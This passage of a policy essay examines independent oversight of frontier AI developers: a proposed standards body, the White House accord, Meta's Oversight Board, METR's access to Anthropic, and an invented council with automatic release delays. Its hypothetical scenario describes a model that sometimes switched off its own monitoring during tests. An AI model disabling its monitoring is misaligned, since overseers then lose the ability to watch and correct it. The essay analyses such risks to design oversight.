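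Smaller rivals fear that the authority would be strong enough to hurt them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be part of the first evaluations, but the authority's standards could apply to them later. They would then face rules that their competitors had written, which was the objection in *Carter Coal*. The companies can reply that a voluntary standard binds nobody, but that would stop being true if insurers, large customers or the government began to demand it.

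### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed a separate, voluntary accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of protection: internal controls, a company team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board to receive their reports and see that problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

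The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

These committees oversee the right people, but the companies' usual voters choose the committee members. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace any director. At Anthropic, the committee is a little more independent of the founders because the trust has a say over some seats. An auditor whom the company hires and pays has the same conflict of interest as the credit-rating agencies, unless someone else chooses or approves the auditor. The proposed Standards Authority would certify auditors, but the same companies would back it.

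On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the SEC, leads it with the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* says it should report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Trump has not said what powers it will have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

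Four members from four agencies may bring different expertise, but Trump can dismiss all of them, so they are no more independent of him than one official would be. That is acceptable for a body that coordinates policy, but not for one that decides whether the president is misusing AI, a role nobody has claimed for it. Its main effect on oversight may be indirect. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own self-regulatory organisation.

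| Body | Who fills the seats | Who can remove members | Who pays | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Firms elect 7, the board appoints 14, and the chief executive has a seat | The SEC, for stated causes | Brokerage firms | Rules and penalties, subject to the SEC |
| Thomas's board | Developers elect the industry's governors; both groups approve independents, whom the agency can veto | Only the board | A levy on sellers of computing power | Rules the agency approves, safety tests and lighter penalties |
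| Standards Authority | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Voluntary standards; enforcement not settled |
| Board committees under the accord | Each company's board | Whoever elects that company's directors | The company | Repairs within the company |
| White House task force | The president | The president | The government | Nothing stated beyond a report |

### State and international bodies

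The constitutional rule about federal officers doesn't apply to state offices, so a state has more freedom to divide the power to appoint. A California bill, SB 1047, would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations specifying which models the law covered and how auditors should check them. The governor would have chosen five members with the state senate's consent, and the leader of each legislative chamber would have chosen two. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

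The governor would have filled most of the seats, even though three appointers shared them. That mattered less than it would on a constitutional court, because the board's task was to restrain companies, not the governor. But a company that had won over the governor would not have needed the other appointers' support. California already had a more balanced model in its Coastal Commission, which controls building near the shore. The governor and the leaders of each legislative chamber fill four voting seats apiece, so no appointer chooses a majority.

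Another Californian proposal, the original 2025 version of the bill SB 813, would have avoided a single council by letting the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. No one could have controlled every certifier by choosing the members of one board, but developers could have picked the most lenient certifier. Competition among certifiers could have improved safety only if the attorney general withdrew licences from lax ones, so much would still have depended on one elected official.

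The European Commission chooses all the members of its Scientific Panel, which has up to 60 experts and advises on enforcing the EU's AI Act. The experts must be independent of AI developers and serve renewable two-year terms. They can formally warn the Commission that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk, but the Commission decides whether to act. Having one appointer does little harm when the panel judges companies, since the companies don't choose its members. It could matter if the Commission wanted to overlook a risk for the sake of trade or European industry, because experts hoping for another term would have to contradict the institution that grants it.

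The United Nations secretary-general proposed 40 experts for its scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Because so many countries vote, no single government can choose the panel or block it. Members serve in a personal capacity, though their home governments may not respect that independence. But the panel can only publish assessments, and the United States, which has legal authority over most of the leading developers, voted against the appointments and called the panel an overreach.

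### The June 2026 order

None of these bodies could have reviewed the strongest known American intervention against a frontier model. According to Thomas, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The administration lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

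The government may have had good reasons, and a dangerous model might require action within hours. But no independent body had to agree that the danger was real, before the order or soon afterwards. Informal negotiation also makes it hard to know whether a company got its model back by fixing a safety problem or by conceding something else.

Thomas cites the episode as a reason to create his board, but the board wouldn't have had the power to stop it. Nothing in his design limits export controls, and he would put the supervising agency in the same department that imposed them. Test results from an independent board would have given Anthropic some useful evidence in a dispute, if a court would hear it.

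Congress could go further by letting such orders take effect at once but expire after, say, two weeks unless a federal judge confirms them. Federal judges have life tenure, and several presidents appointed the current ones. Giving them the decision also avoids creating officers whom the president can dismiss. Judges know little about testing AI models, so they would need evidence from a source that neither the government nor the developer controlled. A private board could provide it without issuing any binding rules. The expiry date would also keep the administration from gaining by delay, since it would have to make its case in time for its order to last.

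## How can executives get round a council whose members are independent?

An executive that can't choose, dismiss or outvote a council's members can still make the council ineffective. It can withhold evidence, restrict the council's money and staff, narrow its jurisdiction, act before the council has time to review a decision, or ignore its advice. Hungary's government narrowed its judicial council's jurisdiction by moving most of the council's powers to a new office.

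Executives can also weaken a council by controlling the publication of its reports. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who oversee the spy agencies, must send its reports to the prime minister before publishing them. In October 2019 it sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference, which he did not clear until after the general election that December. The report came out in July 2020, with some passages replaced by asterisks. Voters could not read the committee's findings before choosing a government, even though Johnson had not changed them.

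### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has the longest record of this kind in technology. Meta, then called Facebook, published the board's charter in 2019. The company chose four co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other early members. Since then, a committee of sitting members has picked candidates, and the trustees of a separate trust have formally appointed them. Members serve up to three terms of three years. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about a post.

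Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. It can't reclaim money it has paid in, so it can't punish the board for a ruling by cutting off that year's funds. But Meta appointed the first trustees, and the board will eventually need more money from the company it oversees.

The Oversight Board's decisions on whether particular posts stay up bind Meta, unless carrying them out would break the law. Its policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, but that figure counts a small change of wording the same as a major reform. The board averages about three binding decisions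 a month, while in late 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts a day. The board can therefore affect most users only through its recommendations, which Meta is free to refuse.

In June 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend his accounts.

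The board has also had trouble getting information. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, the company refused to answer seven of its 46 questions, including some about whether Facebook's design had made his posts more visible. The company also didn't mention cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review, until the board asked how it had handled Trump's account. It then said that cross-check applied to only a small number of decisions. Leaked documents later showed that the programme covered millions of users. The board's members were independent enough to complain publicly that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming", but they learned the programme's real size only because of the leak.

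Meta also has some control over which general questions the board considers. In 2022 it asked for advice on moderating posts about the war in Ukraine, then withdrew the request, citing safety concerns.

#### The policy change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace outside fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users. It also loosened its rules on hateful speech and stopped searching automatically for many less serious violations. The Oversight Board had no power under its charter to review such a change beforehand. It could only wait for cases about individual posts and add recommendations to its rulings.

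On 23 April the board published decisions in 11 cases. It criticised Meta for announcing its rule changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and for not saying publicly whether it had first studied their effect on human rights. By then the new rules had been in force for 15 weeks, and Meta kept most of them. Later that year Meta asked the board which countries to leave out if it extended user-written notes abroad, though it had not sought the board's advice on adopting the policy.

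Meta may have been right about the policy. It argued that its systems had removed too much harmless speech, and the board at first welcomed a new approach to fact-checking. But the episode shows a weakness in the 75% figure. It covers only the advice the board gave, so a company can follow most of that advice and still make its biggest decisions without asking the board.

### What the board's members advise AI companies to do

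Yoshino and Lemos, both members of the Oversight Board, want AI companies to set up similar bodies. They recommend that each body have irrevocable funding, staggered terms and control over its own membership, and that members be dismissed only for cause. Each body should make some binding decisions, publish its reasons and apply standards that the company can't change for convenience, such as international human rights law, which the Oversight Board uses. The company should have to respond publicly even to non-binding advice.

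These protections are mostly sensible, but the two people proposing them have a stake in the model they recommend. Their minimum requirements also omit a right to the company's internal records and a right to review major policy changes before they take effect, both of which would have helped their own board.

They criticize Anthropic's trust for operating in "near-total opacity". Their own article illustrates the difficulty, since it stated in July that trust-appointed directors held a majority of Anthropic's board, though that majority had lapsed in May. They also cite their colleague Suzanne Nossel's complaint that nothing enforces the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and that the document gives users no rights.

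In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) also draws on her time on the board to consider what AI oversight would require. The title refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The comparison fits a company that limits itself in advance, provided that somebody else enforces the limits. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026), a fourth board member, questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluators will provide meaningful oversight.

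People outside the board are less sure it is a good model. The Living Library's *The Meta Oversight Board’s First Term* includes the verdict that it was "a tremendous missed opportunity". In *Meta’s Oversight Board races to govern the AI surge*, Bhattacharya reports that Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, asks whether the board has the capacity and regional reach to find systemic harms and change Meta's products. The board makes three decisions a month, which is some reason to doubt that it does.

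### METR's access to Anthropic

Fortune (2026) points out that the companies that build frontier AI models also decide what counts as passing a safety test. An outside evaluator can check their judgement only if it has access to the same information. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, came unusually close to having that access in 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

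Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this access lasted from 12 August to 29 October. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, but it did not ask to try those models itself and was not given the chance. It also interviewed about 15 key staff, according to passages of its report that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

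METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report METR gave it, and the paper discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

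#### What access revealed

METR's access let it compare the public and private versions of the same document. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, but was more likely to be lower than higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the figure was to two.

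This mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed that threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that the models posed little catastrophic risk. The public learned of this assessment on 5 November, 16 weeks later. Evaluators who reach the right answer after a model has been in use for months can improve the next decision, but not the one they examined.

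#### Who should decide what the public can read?

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

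That argument is serious, since publishing methods for speeding up AI development is unlike publishing a ministry's minutes. But Anthropic itself decided whether its redactions were justified. A redaction could protect the public from a dangerous disclosure or the company from an expensive one, and readers can't tell which. They have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

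A judge or a regulator with the right security clearance could read the full report and decide which passages to remove. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena it from Anthropic. Legislators could read it in private, although the more people have it, the more likely it is to leak.

Anthropic has since agreed to better terms for a separate project. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools. They can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, if METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. The heavy redactions in November therefore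 do not show how the new arrangement will work. METR is the only evaluator with these terms so far, and evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish.

METR's funding is fairly secure from company pressure. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. METR's access is less secure, because a company that grants access voluntarily can later decline to renew it. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations said that companies granted access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

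Leicht, who writes on AI policy, wants the government to secure evaluators' access, partly because companies' answers to lawmakers have proved unreliable. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a former head of responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favours compulsory liability insurance, since insurers would lose money if they underestimated a risk. That might work for ordinary accidents, but no insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes people fear from AI.

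### An illustration: one disputed release

Suppose a council reviews new models from all the large American developers and can delay a release by 30 days. Six of its 11 members are independent, and the industry elects the other five. Nobody has created such a council, and the details below are invented to show how each method of getting round it might work.

A company has built a model that sometimes switched off its own monitoring during tests. The chief executive believes engineers have fixed the problem and wants to launch on 31 March, but the council's independent members have doubts.

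The company sends the council a file that describes the fix but omits two later tests in which the problem came back. The members can't ask about tests they don't know exist. *Guaranteed access* would let the council's staff try the model and search the test records, with the same rights as the company's own risk team. If the 30 days began only after a named executive certified the file as complete, hiding a result would also put the launch at risk. Both safeguards depend on someone recording bad results. Caputo (2024) argues in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that companies' safety teams will be largely ineffective unless they are independent too.

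Checking the fix takes specialists and a lot of computing power. If five developers fund the council equally and this one stops paying, the council loses a fifth of its income during the review. A fixed levy, collected in advance by a public agency, would prevent that, but the company could still offer the council's best tester a job at three times the salary. Banning such moves for a year or two would help, but would also make the council's jobs harder to fill.

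Next, the company relabels the model as an update to an old one and offers it only to its own staff and 200 selected customers. It claims that this isn't a release, so the council has no jurisdiction. The law could close this gap by covering any use outside a test environment, including use by staff, who may already be using the model to help build its successor. If the two sides disagreed about whether the law applied, the delay should continue until a court decided, because otherwise the company would gain from every dispute about definitions.

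#### Who has to win the vote?

The company could also launch between two council meetings, and nobody could recall an open-weight model once people had downloaded it. An *automatic delay* would make any launch within the 30 days unlawful, whether or not the council had met.

Automatic delay also changes which side needs six votes. If the council has to vote for a delay and the five industry members oppose it, all six independent members must agree. If one of them is absent, the vote ties 5–5 and the company can launch. When the delay is automatic, the company needs six votes to end it early. The table assumes that the industry members vote together against delay and that each independent member separately favours it with the probability shown.

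| Chance that the delay holds | All present, 0.9 | All present, 0.7 | One independent absent, 0.9 | One independent absent, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six votes needed to impose it | 53% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, but six votes can end it early | 53% | 12% | 59% | 17% |
| Automatic, and four independents must also agree to end it early | 99.9% | 93% | Over 99.9% | 97% |

An automatic delay alone helps only when an independent member is missing. When everyone is present, the company still needs to persuade just one of the six. Requiring four independents to consent helps far more, but it sometimes holds up a safe model for the full 30 days.

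#### After 30 days

A company that expects the wait can submit its model a month before its planned launch, so the wait hardly delays the release. If the council published a finding on 31 March that the fix doesn't work, the company could still launch that afternoon.

*Published dissents* would help if the vote had gone the other way. If one independent sided with the industry and the council endorsed the model by six votes to five, the five dissenters could still explain their doubts to customers, insurers and legislators. But the company could weaken this safeguard too if it had the right to redact the dissent, so a neutral official would have to make the redactions.

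Only a court or regulator with power to enforce could keep the model off the market after the 30 days. The council would apply before the 30 days ran out, and the delay would continue for perhaps two more weeks while a judge considered the evidence. OpenAI's safety committee can already halt a release without going to court, but only at OpenAI. The court's or regulator's powers should come from a statute. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who consider informal presidential pressure on companies less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutory powers.

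### Which lessons from governments may not apply to companies?

A delayed AI company may lose customers to a rival that launches first, so it has more reason to fight or evade even a short wait than a government has when an upper chamber delays its bill. Competition may also divide the industry members, who the table assumes will vote together, because some might gladly delay a rival's model whether or not it was dangerous. Applying the same automatic wait to every developer would reduce that temptation, and members could abstain from votes on their direct competitors.

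A company can also launch in another country first, which a government can't do with its own laws. A national council would need power over where developers build models as well as where they sell them, or agreements with its counterparts abroad.

Publicity may work less well against companies. A minister who ignores a council's warning may have to explain why to voters, while a company answers mainly to customers and investors, who may care more about how well its model works than about the warning. Publishing the evidence can also be riskier here than in most areas of government, if McCandlish is right that publication would help other developers go faster.

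Courts should find companies easier to restrain than governments, because a company doesn't command the police or write the law. A court can enforce powers that a statute gives the council. But if the company created the council itself, as Meta did, the people whom the council is meant to protect may have no right to sue when the company ignores it.
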